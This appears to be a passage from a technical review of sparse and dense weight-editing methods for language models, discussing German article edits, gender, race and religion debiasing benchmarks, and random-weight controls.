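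The full results from Drechsel and colleagues list significant changes on neutral text for 26 of the 42 edits across all six models, although they describe the changes as mostly non-significant. That description is true of GermanBERT, where five of the seven edits had no significant effect. Many of the significant changes round to zero points, particularly in LLaMA and GermanGPT-2, but ModernGBERT's reach 1.26 points. LLaMA's nominative edit has a larger effect size on neutral text (0.12) than in the target cell (0.10), so these effect sizes are not evidence that the edit mainly affected articles.

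Edits to the masked-word models usually affected the "der" cells more consistently than they affected neutral text. Damage to the models alone would probably not produce this difference.

### General ability after the edit

As a broader check, the researchers ran SuperGLEBer, a set of 29 German language tasks, on the four models with fewer than a billion weights. GermanBERT scored 70.7 before editing and between 70.1 and 70.2 afterwards. Each score has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.4, so the intervals overlap.

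The drop is nearly the same for all seven edits, although the shifts in their target cells range from 0.01 to 3.70 points. If the edits had caused it, stronger edits should probably have produced larger drops. A difference in how the researchers ran or saved the edited models could also explain a constant drop, but they do not investigate this. GBERT and GermanGPT-2 stayed within 0.1 points of their original scores.

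EuroBERT's score fell more, from 68.3 to as low as 67.0. This drop is larger than the confidence intervals would explain, even though every edit had passed the 99% rule. The two largest models were not tested on the benchmark because of the computing power it required, so this check is missing for ModernGBERT, whose edits had the largest effects.

In some benchmark tasks that ask for the names of people and places, both the original and edited models returned nothing and scored zero. Drechsel and colleagues attribute this to incompatible software. The failure affects the original and edited models equally, but it means these tasks cannot show whether editing damaged the models.

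### Overlap among the most affected weights

The researchers also compared the edits without applying them. For each contrast, they ranked the language model's weights by the absolute value of W_d, the part of the decoder that h multiplies, and kept the top 1,000. The top-k overlap is the share of these 1,000 weights that two edits have in common.

For each pair of words, the researchers took the two edits with the greatest overlap and averaged that overlap over the six models. The averages range from 75% to 90%. A control group of four edits for different pairs of words reached an overlap of 38.9%. Two random sets of 1,000 weights in a model the size of GermanBERT would share about 0.01 weights on average. Even the control edits overlap far more than this, so some weights evidently matter for many contrasts.

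Reporting only the greatest overlap hides how much it varies within a group. The published counts for GermanBERT allow a finer comparison, which leaves out the five contrasts between "der" and "die" because their counts are harder to separate:

| What the two edits have in common | Overlap in GermanBERT |
|---|---|
| Both words, and both edits contrast genders or both contrast cases | 56–92% |
| Both words, but one edit contrasts genders and the other contrasts cases | 45–50% |
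| One word | 26–27% |
| No words | 19–24% |

Edits for the same two words affect many of the same weights, but they overlap less when the grammatical contrast changes. This suggests that the weights GRADIEND selects in GermanBERT depend on both the words and the grammar. The difference is less clear in other models. In LLaMA, the corresponding ranges for edits that share both words are 80–92% and 75–86%.

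Some of the highest overlaps also come from shared training data. The edit for the feminine and masculine dative and the edit for the feminine and neuter dative train on the same feminine dative sentences. Mislabelled genitive sentences may raise the overlap further for "des".

The control group shows that article edits do not all overlap by 75% or more. It does not isolate the effect of shared words, because no two control edits have both words in common. Two edits that swap "der" and "die" start their backward passes from exactly the same numbers, so their gradients should be similar in the last layers regardless of the grammar. Sharing only one word makes little difference. Across the six models, control edits with one common word overlap by 33% on average, and those with none by 30%. The exact pair therefore seems to matter much more than either word alone.

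A stricter control would swap "der" and "die" in gaps where neither belongs, such as the place of a verb. If this edit overlapped strongly with the grammatical edits, the overlap would mainly reflect the two words themselves. It would also help to measure the overlap between two training runs of the same edit. An 80% overlap between different edits is close to that baseline if repeated runs overlap by 85%, but well below it if they overlap by 99%.

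Drechsel and colleagues checked whether their choice of 1,000 weights mattered. Edits for the same pair of words overlapped more than the controls at every cut-off up to 10,000 weights. But the ranking describes only a tiny part of each edit, because the dense update also changes all the other weights. The ranking also leaves out b_d, which the decoder adds. The researchers did not apply the changes to the shared weights alone, so the experiment does not show that these weights cause the spillover.

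### A comparison of 45 edits in one model

Drechsel and Herbold later repeated the overlap analysis on a wider range of contrasts in multilingual BERT, a masked-word model trained on many languages. They compared 45 GRADIEND edits, averaging results over three training runs for each. The contrasts included German articles, English pronouns, race, religion and sentiment.

Edits from the same family again usually shared more of their top 1,000 weights than edits from different families. German edits overlapped more when they shared word forms, as in the earlier study. The race and religion edits overlapped more than most pairs from different families.

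The comparison extends the finding to a seventh model and reduces the risk that the finding depends on a single training run. It also shows that most unrelated edits in the same model overlap less than the German ones. But it uses the same method and has no null controls, such as edits trained on meaningless contrasts, so it separates the effect of shared words from that of shared grammar no better than the original study did.

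### Do the results show memorisation?

Drechsel and colleagues investigated whether models choose articles by a rule about gender and case or rely on memorised links between words and contexts.

The researchers argue that if the model used a rule, an edit for the masculine nominative should either stay in that cell or spread to grammatically related ones. But the edit also affects the feminine dative and genitive, which share the word "der" with the target but neither its gender nor its case. Edits for the same two words also rely on many of the same weights. The researchers conclude that a strictly rule-based account is unlikely to be enough and that models memorise articles at least to some extent.

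There is good evidence that the edits spread beyond their target. This is weaker evidence of memorisation, because a model that follows the rule perfectly could produce the same results. Such a model might first determine gender and case and then look up the article. The masculine nominative and the feminine dative both take "der", and the model may use the same late weights to give "der" a high score for both. An edit that changes those weights will affect both combinations, however the model arrived at the article.

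Memorisation does not clearly predict the spillover either. If a model had separately memorised that *Baum* takes "der" as a subject and that *Stadt* takes "der" as an indirect object, weakening the link for *Baum* would not necessarily affect *Stadt*. Spillover shows that the two predictions depend on some of the same weights, but not whether those weights store grammar, memorised phrases or just the word "der".

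GRADIEND's design may also make effects on words easier to find than effects on grammar. Every sentence in a contrast pushes the same two words the same way, while the weights that identify gender and case may differ from noun to noun. A single direction learned from thousands of sentences will tend to keep what those sentences have in common. The researchers partly acknowledge this limitation.

The paper's control group comes closest to answering the objection about shared words. It shows that not all article edits overlap strongly, but a rule-following model with shared late weights would also pass that test.

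The researchers argue that if models do not handle even German articles, a small and regular system, by a strict rule, they are also likely to depend on memorisation for more complex grammar. It is at least as plausible that models would learn general rules for more complex grammar. A model can easily memorise six words and twelve cells, but a general rule is more useful when a system has thousands of possible forms.

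### LLaMA and the added classifier

LLaMA is the largest of the six models and the only one in which "der" did not lose probability in the feminine dative and genitive. Drechsel and colleagues suggest that larger models may memorise less, but they warn that their range of models is too limited for firm conclusions about size.

Other results give further reasons for caution:

- ModernGBERT is the second-largest model and has the largest spillover in percentage points.
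- EuroBERT is much smaller but kept its nominative edit better contained than ModernGBERT did.
- LLaMA's shifts were at most 0.09 points in any target cell, which leaves little room to observe spillover.
- LLaMA's edits overlap especially strongly. All five of its edits for "der" and "die" have 774 of their top 1,000 weights in common, compared with 268 in GermanBERT.

The last point is a problem for the overall argument. If shared weights are evidence of memorisation, LLaMA appears to memorise more than GermanBERT, but its probability shifts suggest that it memorises less.

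The added classifier could contribute to both results. All the gradients pass through it, so it could make different edits look alike and also weaken their effects. GermanGPT-2 has the same kind of classifier but still shows the spillover, so the classifier does not fully explain LLaMA's behaviour.

Drechsel and colleagues reply that the left-to-right models generally agree with the others, which suggests that the classifier had limited influence. They accept that it probably caused some of the unusual results on neutral examples. Their main finding does not depend on this reply, because all four masked-word models show the spillover without an added classifier. But LLaMA is the only model that supports the suggested trend with model size, so that suggestion relies on the reply being right.

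Tests with invented nouns could separate the two hypotheses more directly. Drechsel and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models inflected made-up words with uneven success. For German articles, an experimenter could give a model "Der Flinz ist neu" ("the Flinz is new") and ask for the article in "mit ___ Flinz" ("with the Flinz"). The model cannot have memorised "dem Flinz", so if it consistently produced "dem" for many such nouns, it would have to be applying some general pattern that links the two cases.

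## Testing containment on English gender bias

A blank for a German article has one right answer, so an experimenter knows which predictions an edit should leave unchanged. Gender bias is harder to test because neither "he" nor "she" is wrong in a sentence like "The nurse said that ___ was tired". The aim is usually to stop the model from predicting the pronoun from the occupation. The edit should do this without harming the model's general ability or changing the predicted pronoun where the text states the gender, as in "The king laughed because ___". Most benchmarks test general ability but not pronouns where gender is stated.

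### What the benchmarks measure

Drechsel and Herbold used two measures of bias. The first, StereoSet, gives the model a sentence with a gap, such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", and three words to fill it: a stereotypical one ("soft"), an anti-stereotypical one ("determined") and a meaningless one ("fish"). The stereotype score is the percentage of examples in which the model rates the stereotypical word as more likely than the anti-stereotypical one, so 50% indicates no overall bias. The score ignores how much more likely the model rates one word than the other, and a weak language model can score close to 50%. ALBERT, a small masked-word model that Yu and colleagues tested, scored exactly 50% before any edit, but rated meaningful words as more likely than meaningless ones only 57% of the time.

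The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) measures associations in a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text in the model. For example, it can test whether the embeddings of sentences about stereotypically male occupations are closer to those of sentences containing men's names than to those of sentences containing women's names. A larger effect size means a stronger association. SEAT does not measure predictions, so it can miss a change in the words that a model predicts.

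Three other scores measure general ability. StereoSet's language score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful word to the meaningless one. This is a fairly weak check, because words like "fish" are easy to reject. GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of harder language-understanding tasks, but experimenters train the edited model further on each task before testing it, which can repair some of the damage from the edit. None of these scores is designed to detect whether the edited model uses the wrong pronoun for words like "king".

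The bias measures can also give conflicting results. Lutz and colleagues scored their stereotypical and anti-stereotypical BERT models on StereoSet, WEAT and CrowS-Pairs. WEAT, the forerunner of SEAT, compares the embeddings of single words. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model scores a stereotypical sentence higher than a version about a different group.

| Measure | Value for no bias | Stereotypical model | Anti-stereotypical model |
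|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT | 0 | 0.93 | −0.75 |
| StereoSet | 50 | 61.0 | 58.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 50 | 57.9 | 52.8 |

WEAT shows opposite biases in the two models, while StereoSet gives them nearly the same score. WEAT contains many of the words that the researchers used to create the bias, and StereoSet covers a wider range of associations. A large change in particular associations can therefore produce only a small change in the StereoSet score.

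### GRADIEND on seven models

Drechsel and Herbold compared dense GRADIEND edits with up to seven other methods on the seven models from their English experiments. For each bias measure, they ranked the variants, expressed the ranks as proportions (higher is better) and averaged them over the models. The table shows some of the gender results, with changes in general ability in percentage points.

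| Variant | Mean rank | StereoSet rank | SEAT rank | Language score | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced GRADIEND edit + INLP | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.84 | −0.39 | −0.47 | −1.72 |
| INLP | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.72 | +0.10 | +0.13 | −0.82 |
| Balanced GRADIEND edit | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.42 | −0.73 | 0.00 | −0.63 |
| Training on gender-swapped text | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.45 | +0.23 | +0.45 | +1.37 |
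| GRADIEND edit towards women | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.21 | −0.75 | −0.09 | +0.41 |
| GRADIEND edit towards men | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.44 | −0.33 | +0.94 | −0.35 |
| Unedited model | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.23 | – | – | – |

The balanced edit ranked well above the unedited model, with little loss of general ability. It was also the highest-ranked method that only changes weights, but its lead over training on gender-swapped text was very small. The figures for gender-swapped training leave out the two LLaMA models, and that method's three general scores rose slightly. Ranks give only the order of the methods, so a mean rank of 0.46 does not mean the edit removed 46% of the bias. The researchers found that no method eliminated bias on every measure.

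Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a simple classifier to predict gender from the model's embeddings, removes the part of the embeddings that the classifier relies on, and repeats both steps. Combining INLP with the balanced edit gave the best rank by a clear margin. But INLP processes the embeddings each time the model runs, so the combination loses the convenience of a plain weight edit. It also had a larger side effect, lowering the SuperGLUE score by 1.72 points, slightly more than the 1.45-point sum of the separate losses from the edit and INLP.

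A good rank on these tests doesn't show that an edit has balanced the two genders. Drechsel and Herbold deliberately chose one edit to favour women and another to favour men, yet both ranked above the unedited model. The edit towards women did as well as the balanced edit on StereoSet, and the edit towards men did as well as the balanced edit on SEAT. This may be because both tests measure links between gender and particular traits or occupations. A model that wrote "she" for everyone would treat nurses and engineers alike, but it would still be biased.

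### Race and religion

The edits for race did much more damage. The edit for the contrast between Asian and Black terms lowered the StereoSet language score by 8.14 points, from 87.46 to 79.32, GLUE by 2.79 and SuperGLUE by 3.40. Its mean rank was 0.44, the same as the unedited model's. The Asian/White edit raised the mean rank to 0.58 but lowered the language score by 5.45 points. The Black/White edit lowered the language score by only 0.09 points, but it also lowered the mean rank to 0.36.

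For religion, the three edited models had ranks between 0.42 and 0.44, compared with 0.33 for the unedited model. Their language scores fell by 0.38 to 2.70 points.

No method significantly improved SEAT for race or religion. For race, several debiasing methods have a higher mean rank than the unedited model in Drechsel and Herbold's table, although they write that the unedited model beat every method on average. On SEAT alone, the unedited model ties with INLP for first place.

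The averages also hide some successes. The Asian/Black edit to GPT-2 and the Christian/Muslim edit to RoBERTa significantly improved bias scores without significantly harming general ability. No other method that changes weights achieved this for race or religion.

Drechsel and Herbold attribute the weaker averages to noisier training data and to using only one contrast per edit. The balanced bias score may also have contributed, because it sets no fixed limit on the loss of general ability. Repeating the race experiment under the 99% rule from the German study would show how much of the damage a stricter limit could prevent.

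### Earlier edits to selected weights

Earlier evidence comes from PCGU and local contrastive editing, which change only some of a model's weights. PCGU selects weight vectors whose gradients for two pronouns point in different directions. Yu and colleagues tested it on half of their StereoSet examples and used the other half to choose when to stop training. The table gives their results for vectors split by input.

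| Model | Vectors changed | Stereotype score | Language score | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, uncased | 14,000 | 51.4 → 49.6 | 77.2 → 76.8 | 60.5 → 59.7 |
| BERT, cased | 3,000 | 56.9 → 53.4 | 87.3 → 83.7 | 55.1 → 54.8 |
| RoBERTa | 22,000 | 62.5 → 57.0 | 91.7 → 83.9 | 59.3 → 58.4 |
| ALBERT | 1,000 | 50.0 → 48.1 | 56.7 → 53.7 | 56.8 → 44.8 |

In the cased BERT and RoBERTa, the stereotype score moved closer to 50, but the language score fell by 3.6 and 7.8 points respectively. The CrowS-Pairs score hardly changed in three of the four models. The researchers think this is because PCGU's gradient resembles the StereoSet calculation more closely than the CrowS-Pairs one. The main score also measures gender bias only loosely, because only about 12% of their StereoSet data concerns gender directly, while 46% concerns race.

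A few hand-written sentences tested containment more directly. In "The professor had to write ___ keynote", the cased or uncased BERT model could avoid gender by choosing "a" or "the". The combined probability of these two words was 88% before the edit and 86% afterwards, while that of "his" and "her" rose from 7% to 10%. In "The runner tied ___ shoes", the edit brought the probabilities of "his" and "her" closer together. It had almost no effect on "Men run ___ than women do", where "faster" kept about 90% of the probability. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model may store facts and biases in separate places, but these few sentences can't establish that. None of them tests how the model refers to a person whose gender the text states.

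The researchers also tried a more flexible version of PCGU. It made whichever pronoun the model currently preferred less likely and the other more likely, instead of using employment-related news statistics to decide which pronoun to lower. Balancing each sentence separately in this way left the scores close to those of the unedited models, so the original method seems to depend on pushing consistently against known stereotypes.

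PCGU had worse side effects in larger models. Dige and colleagues used it to reduce bias about nine characteristics, including gender, race and age. In LLaMA-2 7B, changing 25% of the vectors lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 66.7 to 61.3, but perplexity rose from 8.79 to 10.80, and accuracy on the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA fell from 62.0% to 49.0%. Stronger edits made the model repeat the letters A and B in ordinary text. The training examples used these letters as answer labels, so the edits had evidently affected how the model handled the task's format as well as its bias.

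The same researchers also fine-tuned the model on biased text and subtracted a fraction of the resulting weight change. This lowered the CrowS-Pairs score further, to 58.8, with a perplexity of 8.89 and a TriviaQA score of 61.8%. Choosing a subset of vectors therefore did not guarantee better containment. But the two methods used different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of selection.

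Local contrastive editing changed far fewer weights. By editing less than 0.5% of them, Lutz and colleagues could shift a model's bias towards or away from that of a reference model with the opposite stereotype. Moving the selected weights twice the distance to the reference model completely removed the bias as measured by WEAT. Most edits raised perplexity only slightly. The exception was setting the weights with the largest differences to zero, which raised perplexity by 9.5 and lowered the StereoSet language score by 2.7 points.

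The researchers then fine-tuned the edited models on two GLUE tasks. For one target model, accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, was 83.8% to 83.9% after mask-based edits, compared with 84.4% for the original BERT. The drop in accuracy was nearly the same for every edit, so it may come from the earlier fine-tuning and removal of weights that all the edited models shared, rather than from the edits themselves.

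In most of these experiments, the edit reversed a bias that the researchers had just added. They also tried a more realistic target, a model fine-tuned on separate, ordinary Wikipedia text. Moving this model away from the stereotypical model removed its bias, as measured by WEAT. Using the anti-stereotypical model as the reference gave mixed results.

### Keeping gender that the text states

*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) sets a harder test. An edited model should not favour "he" because of a stereotype in "The salesperson laughed because ___", but it should still expect "he" in "The king laughed because ___". The paper's method, 2DAMA, tries to remove the stereotype while keeping the stated, or factual, gender.

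2DAMA changes weights permanently but does not use gradients to select them. The researchers choose a block of layers in the upper half of the model and edit a whole matrix in each, so the edit is dense within those layers. It works as follows:

1. Put 219 occupations with no stated gender into 11 sentence templates, and do the same with 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen".
2. Record each chosen layer's input for these sentences, and find the outputs that would make gendered words most likely.
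3. Identify the directions in the layer's output that vary with stereotypes or with factual gender.
4. Change the matrix to remove the stereotype directions, except those that mainly carry factual gender.

The removal step adapts LEACE, an existing method for erasing a concept. If X is a list of internal values and Z is the unwanted signal, LEACE finds the matrix P that:

- minimises the average of ‖PX − X‖²
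- makes the covariance of PX and Z zero

It changes the values as little as possible while removing every linear link to the signal. Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that this leaves factual gender intact if the two signals occupy perpendicular directions and are independent once X is known. They accept that real models are unlikely to meet these conditions. 2DAMA therefore keeps a direction if its stereotype signal is small enough compared with its factual signal, with the limit set by a threshold t.

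In one layer of Llama 2 13B, factual gender was concentrated in a few directions, while stereotypes were spread over many. 2DAMA erased 712 directions in this layer and preserved 12. This removed 99.6% of the covariance with stereotypes, but also 69.4% of the covariance with factual gender.

To measure the effect on predictions, the researchers fitted this equation to a separate set of occupations and other words for people:

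- P(he) − P(she) = a_s × stereotype score + a_f × factual score + constant

Both scores run from −1 for female to +1 for male. An ideal edit would bring a_s to zero and leave a_f unchanged. The table also includes the version of the method that removes gender without protecting the factual signal.

| Model | Edit | a_s (stereotype) | a_f (factual) | a_f ÷ a_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | none | 0.234 | 0.311 | 1.33 |
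| | without protection | 0.118 | 0.171 | 1.45 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.128 | 0.187 | 1.46 |
| Llama 2 13B | none | 0.244 | 0.322 | 1.32 |
| | without protection | 0.098 | 0.159 | 1.62 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 1.73 |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 0.262 | 0.333 | 1.27 |
| | without protection | 0.084 | 0.157 | 1.87 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 1.49 |

2DAMA only partly passes the harder test because it halved the influence of stereotypes in Llama 2 13B but also cut the influence of factual gender by 36%. For a word with a factual score of 1, the factual part of the gap between "he" and "she" shrank from 32 to 21 percentage points.

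2DAMA preserved more factual gender than the unprotected version in all three models, but it also left more of the stereotype. The ratio in the last column helps distinguish better targeting from a weaker edit. By this measure, protection improved targeting in Llama 2 13B, made almost no difference in Llama 2 7B and made targeting worse in Llama 3 8B. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore come from a weaker edit.

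The side effects also varied, with perplexity rising by about 1% in Llama 2 13B and 11% in Llama 2 7B. The smaller model's increase is well above the limit of about 1% in the German study, although the test texts were different.

### Gender in translation

The distinction matters more in translation, because English often leaves out gender that German must express. For example, "the doctor" becomes either "der Arzt" or "die Ärztin". Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R, a translation model with 13 billion weights, using sentences in which the next German word would be "Der" or "Die", and similar ones for Czech.

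The test used WinoMT, a set of English sentences in which context reveals a worker's gender. The stereotype gap is the difference in score between workers who fit a gender stereotype and those who contradict it. The gender gap is the difference in score between men and women. COMET automatically estimates translation quality.

| Language | Edit | Stereotype gap | Gender gap | COMET, from English |
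|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | none | 30.5 | 3.7 | 86.7 |
| | without protection | 20.5 | 10.0 | 85.3 |
| | 2DAMA, t = 0.05 | 22.6 | 3.3 | 85.1 |
| | 2DAMA, t = 1 | 22.1 | −10.1 | 85.4 |
| Czech | none | 26.3 | 2.1 | 89.7 |
| | without protection | 21.6 | 17.7 | 88.6 |
| | 2DAMA, t = 0.05 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 88.5 |
| | 2DAMA, t = 1 | 22.4 | 7.2 | 88.8 |

Every edit narrowed the stereotype gap, but without protection the gap between men and women grew in both languages. 2DAMA avoided this in German at the lower threshold, but in Czech it only limited the increase. At the higher threshold, the German gap reversed, so the model did better on women than on men.

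Translation quality fell by 0.9 to 1.6 points from English but by at most 0.1 points into English, where the model rarely has to mark gender on nouns and articles. Testing only translation into English could have missed most of this side effect.

Editing with sentences in one language also affected the model's bias in others. Editing with German sentences reduced the Czech stereotype gap from 26.3 to 15.1 but widened the Czech gender gap from 2.1 to 21.6. Editing with English sentences reduced the German stereotype gap only from 30.5 to 28.5. These figures warrant some caution because the paper reports the German gap after an apparently identical German edit as 22.6 in one place and 14.4 in another.

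### Masculine, feminine and neutral wording

An edit that makes "he" less likely may increase "she", "they" or both, and a test with only two genders cannot distinguish these outcomes. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) measures masculine, feminine and gender-neutral wording. Its method switches off selected neurons while the model writes, rather than editing weights.

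The researchers looked for neurons that were more active for one kind of wording (masculine, feminine or neutral) than for the other two. They then asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to rewrite sentences in one of the three forms while the neurons for the other two were switched off. For a feminine rewrite, for example, they switched off the masculine and neutral neurons. They measured each kind of wording as a percentage of all words and compared the results with those for the same request with no neurons switched off. The test succeeded if the percentage of requested wording did not decrease and the percentages of the other two kinds did.

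By this standard, the method succeeded in all eight tests with masculine or feminine targets, across two models and two datasets, but in only one of the four with neutral targets. For neutral rewrites by Llama on the larger dataset, the share of neutral words fell by 0.31 percentage points.

Most of the successful changes were small. In one feminine test with Qwen, feminine words rose by 0.17 percentage points, or about one extra word in 600, while masculine words fell by 0.04 points and neutral words by 0.09. Two older methods for selecting neurons had larger effects and more leakage. With one of them, Llama's feminine rewrites gained 3.54 points of masculine words and lost 4.37 points of feminine ones. The new method's leakage is low partly because its effect is weak, so a fair comparison would adjust the methods to change the requested wording by the same amount.

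Human judgements were more favourable. Two annotators found the requested gender in 99.0% and 94.4% of masked outputs, up from 85.4% and 86.9% without masking. They disagreed about whether masking preserved meaning. One found meaning preserved slightly more often with masking, while the other found it preserved in 85.9% of outputs, down from 93.4%, a possible side effect that word counts alone would not show.

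### English pronouns and German gender

The edits to ALMA-R suggest that models share some gender information between languages. Drechsel and Herbold looked for similar links in multilingual BERT with a method they call cross-encoding. For each class, such as "she", they take the GRADIEND encoders trained on contrasts that include it and set their signs so that the class gets a positive output. They then give these encoders gradients from other classes, such as the German feminine nominative. A positive output means the encoders place the new class on the same side as "she".

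The analysis linked "he" and "she" with the German masculine and feminine in some grammatical cases. It also linked Muslim terms with Asian and Black terms and with negative sentiment, and Christian and Jewish terms with White terms.

Drechsel and Herbold treat these patterns only as hypotheses because they ran no null controls. An encoder outputs a number for any gradient, even one unrelated to the trained concept. They averaged over three training runs, which makes the results more stable, but a stable pattern can still be meaningless.

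Even a real association could have more than one cause. The model might use some of the same weights for the gender of people and the gender of nouns. Or the association could come from the German training sentences that mention people, since words for men are usually masculine and words for women usually feminine. Testing nouns for people separately from nouns for objects would help distinguish these explanations.

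Cross-encoding also tests only the encoder, but a weight edit comes from the decoder. To test whether the association causes spillover, an experimenter could apply an edit for German articles to multilingual BERT and measure "he" and "she" in English sentences.

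## Testing whether the choice of weights matters

A sparse edit might work just as well on almost any equally large set of weights, so its success alone doesn't show that the selection rule matters. Repeating the edit with the same number of randomly chosen weights would test this.

### Random weights at equal size

Syed ran this control on Qwen3.5-0.8B, for an edit to a reasoning habit rather than gender. When this model reasons before answering, it usually repeats itself until it reaches its token limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it finished only one or two of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test. It still scored 15.4% because an unfinished answer could count as correct.

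For the main edits, Syed trained the weights with the largest summed gradients. For the control, Syed ranked the weights by random noise and trained the top ones in the same way. Each score is the average of two sets of answers.

| Weights trained | Chosen by gradient | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39.0% | not tested |
| 1,398 | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| 139,750 | 45.5% | 43.4% |

When the edit changed 1,398 weights, the choice of weights accounted for nearly all of the improvement, because the random edit barely outperformed the unedited model. At 139,750 weights, random positions worked almost as well as chosen ones. Syed tested no random edits between these sizes, which differ by a factor of 100, so we don't know where in that range the choice stops mattering much.

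Even the largest edit covers only about one weight in 6,000, so an edit can look very sparse and still include enough weights that their location hardly matters. With that many weights to adjust, training can probably produce the same change by combining many small contributions.

The habit may also be unusually easy to fix. With reasoning off, the unedited model scores 41.0%, so the edits mostly let it use an ability it already had. Training a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a compact update that altered 409 million weights, also gave 41.0%. Changing the article for one gender and case might need more specific weights, so the sizes in the table don't directly apply to German.

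### What a random control can rule out

Syed's control trains the randomly chosen weights, so it tests whether training other weights could have the same effect. A different control applies a random change without training, which tests whether any change of that size would have the same effect.

*Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) uses random changes to check an AI agent's edits to a small mathematics model. The agent tried to raise BLEU, a score for how closely an answer's notation matches a reference. In one run, it picked 64 matrix columns with large gradients and trained changes to them, and BLEU on second-order differential equations rose from 0.461 to 0.590. Random columns in the same layers gave 0.463 to 0.468, and a random direction in the agent's columns gave 0.457. Simply asking the model to use the reference notation gave 0.450.

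The agent's edit was clearly more than a random disturbance, but two other, separate sets of weights could produce a similar change. In one run, the agent changed two rows of the embedding matrix and BLEU rose to 0.571. In another, it changed 85 columns in the last layer and BLEU rose to 0.551.

None of the edits made the model better at mathematics. When the researchers substituted the answers back into the equations, 80% to 84% were correct, compared with 88% before editing, a difference of two to four problems out of 50 that could be chance. The gain came from notation, and the random controls could not have revealed this. An edit for German articles needs a similar independent check, such as the probabilities in the other gender-case cells.

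A random control for GRADIEND also needs its own step size. Suppose an editor keeps the proposed changes to a random k of the n weights in a dense update, without rescaling them. To first order, the shift in the target and the leak into another contrast both shrink, on average, to k/n of their size under the full update, so a random 1% of the weights gives about 1% of the shift. At the same α, almost any selection rule would shift the target more than this control, whether or not the rule improved containment.

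The fairer comparison is the leak per unit of shift. In the earlier example with six weights, changing all of them gave a ratio of 0.37. Changing a random pair gave the same ratio, with an average shift of 9α and an average leak of 3.3α. Changing the two weights with the largest gradients gave 0.36, so choosing weights by gradient size made the edit much stronger than choosing them at random but barely reduced the leak per unit of shift.

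### An edit that acts as a constant vector

Most of the weights in Syed's 1,398-weight edit multiply four nearly constant input channels in the first three layers. The steadiest has an average of −2.69 and a standard deviation of 0.07, a ratio of 40 in absolute value. For the median channel in that layer, the ratio is only 0.15.

Changing the weights on these channels therefore adds almost the same vector everywhere:

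- added vector = sum over the edited channels of (average value × change in weights)

To test this explanation, Syed trained a new edit on all 4,096 weights attached to the four channels. It scored 44.9%, while an edit to four random channels in the same matrices scored 20.5%. Syed then calculated the vector that the successful edit should add in each of the three layers, and added those vectors to the unedited model as it ran. The results for 96 problems were:

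| Model | Score | Problems finished |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 11.5% | 1 |
| Edited weights | 42.7% | 69 |
| Unedited, with three added vectors | 45.8% | 57 |

The added vectors matched the edit's accuracy but did not reproduce its full effect on whether the model finished. They reproduced most of its effect on individual predictions. On 38 samples of reasoning, the model with added vectors predicted the same most likely next token as the edited model 98.1% of the time, compared with 93.2% for the unedited model.

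This explanation covers only part of the original edit. The 510 weights outside the four channels scored about 33% on their own, while the 888 inside them scored about 25%. Syed did not test whether those 510 weights also act as a constant.

A constant vector can still affect predictions differently across contexts, because later layers combine it with their other inputs. On looping text, the edit lowered the average probability of the marker that ends the reasoning but raised its peak probability. A constant vector in an early layer could likewise favour "die" more strongly in some German sentences than in others. If an edit added the vector just before the model computes the final word scores, it would favour "die" by about the same amount everywhere.

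### Checking whether an edit depends on its input

An experimenter can measure how much the vector that an edit adds varies across positions in a text. Syed did this for the separate edit that GPT-6 Astra wrote for the same model without using gradients. That edit changes 131,072 weights in two middle layers. The amount it adds has a standard deviation slightly larger than its average, and was 40% to 56% larger on looping text than on finished reasoning. Both edits address the same fault, but only Astra's responds strongly to the input.

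It would be useful to make the same measurement for German articles, recording the added vector for each of the twelve combinations of gender and case. The edit could then be replaced with the overall average of these vectors and the article probabilities measured again. If the probabilities matched those of the edited model, the edit would be acting as a general shift, regardless of gender and case, and its weights would be poor evidence of where the model stores either. If the replacement removed the difference between masculine and feminine nouns, the edit would depend on information about the noun.

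Other kinds of text provide another check. Syed trained the edits on mathematics problems and then tried the 139,750-weight edit on two other tests:

| Test | Score before | Score after | Finished before | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.6% | 56.1% | 18 of 1,319 | 1,244 of 1,319 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 27.4% | 23.8% | 61 of 164 | 36 of 164 |

The improvement carried over to other mathematics problems but not to code, where the score fell slightly, possibly by chance. A German edit trained on Wikipedia could have similar limits, so anyone making one should also test it on fiction, conversation or other kinds of text.

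### Random controls in studies of gender

When Lutz and colleagues edited gender stereotypes in BERT, they applied the same kinds of edit to an equal number of random weights as a control. The random edits changed the bias scores little or not at all, while edits to the weights their localisation methods chose, less than 0.5% of the total, had a clear effect. This is good evidence that location mattered in their models. But they chose the weights by comparing two finished models, so the experiment does not test gradient-based selection.

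The control edits the same number of randomly chosen weights, but it doesn't match the size of the change. The main edit moves each weight towards its value in a model with the opposite bias, and one of the selection methods picks the weights that differ most between the two models. Random weights usually differ less, so the same α changes them less. The researchers also tried much larger values of α, and the random edits still left the bias almost unchanged, which partly answers this objection.

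The evidence is weaker for gradient-based selection. In their main results, Yu and colleagues compared PCGU with two other debiasing methods, DPCE and AutoDebias. This comparison tests the whole procedure rather than its choice of vectors. A control that edits randomly chosen vectors would be particularly useful for PCGU because Dige and colleagues found that lower-ranked vectors in LLaMA-2 7B were easier to change than the top-ranked ones.

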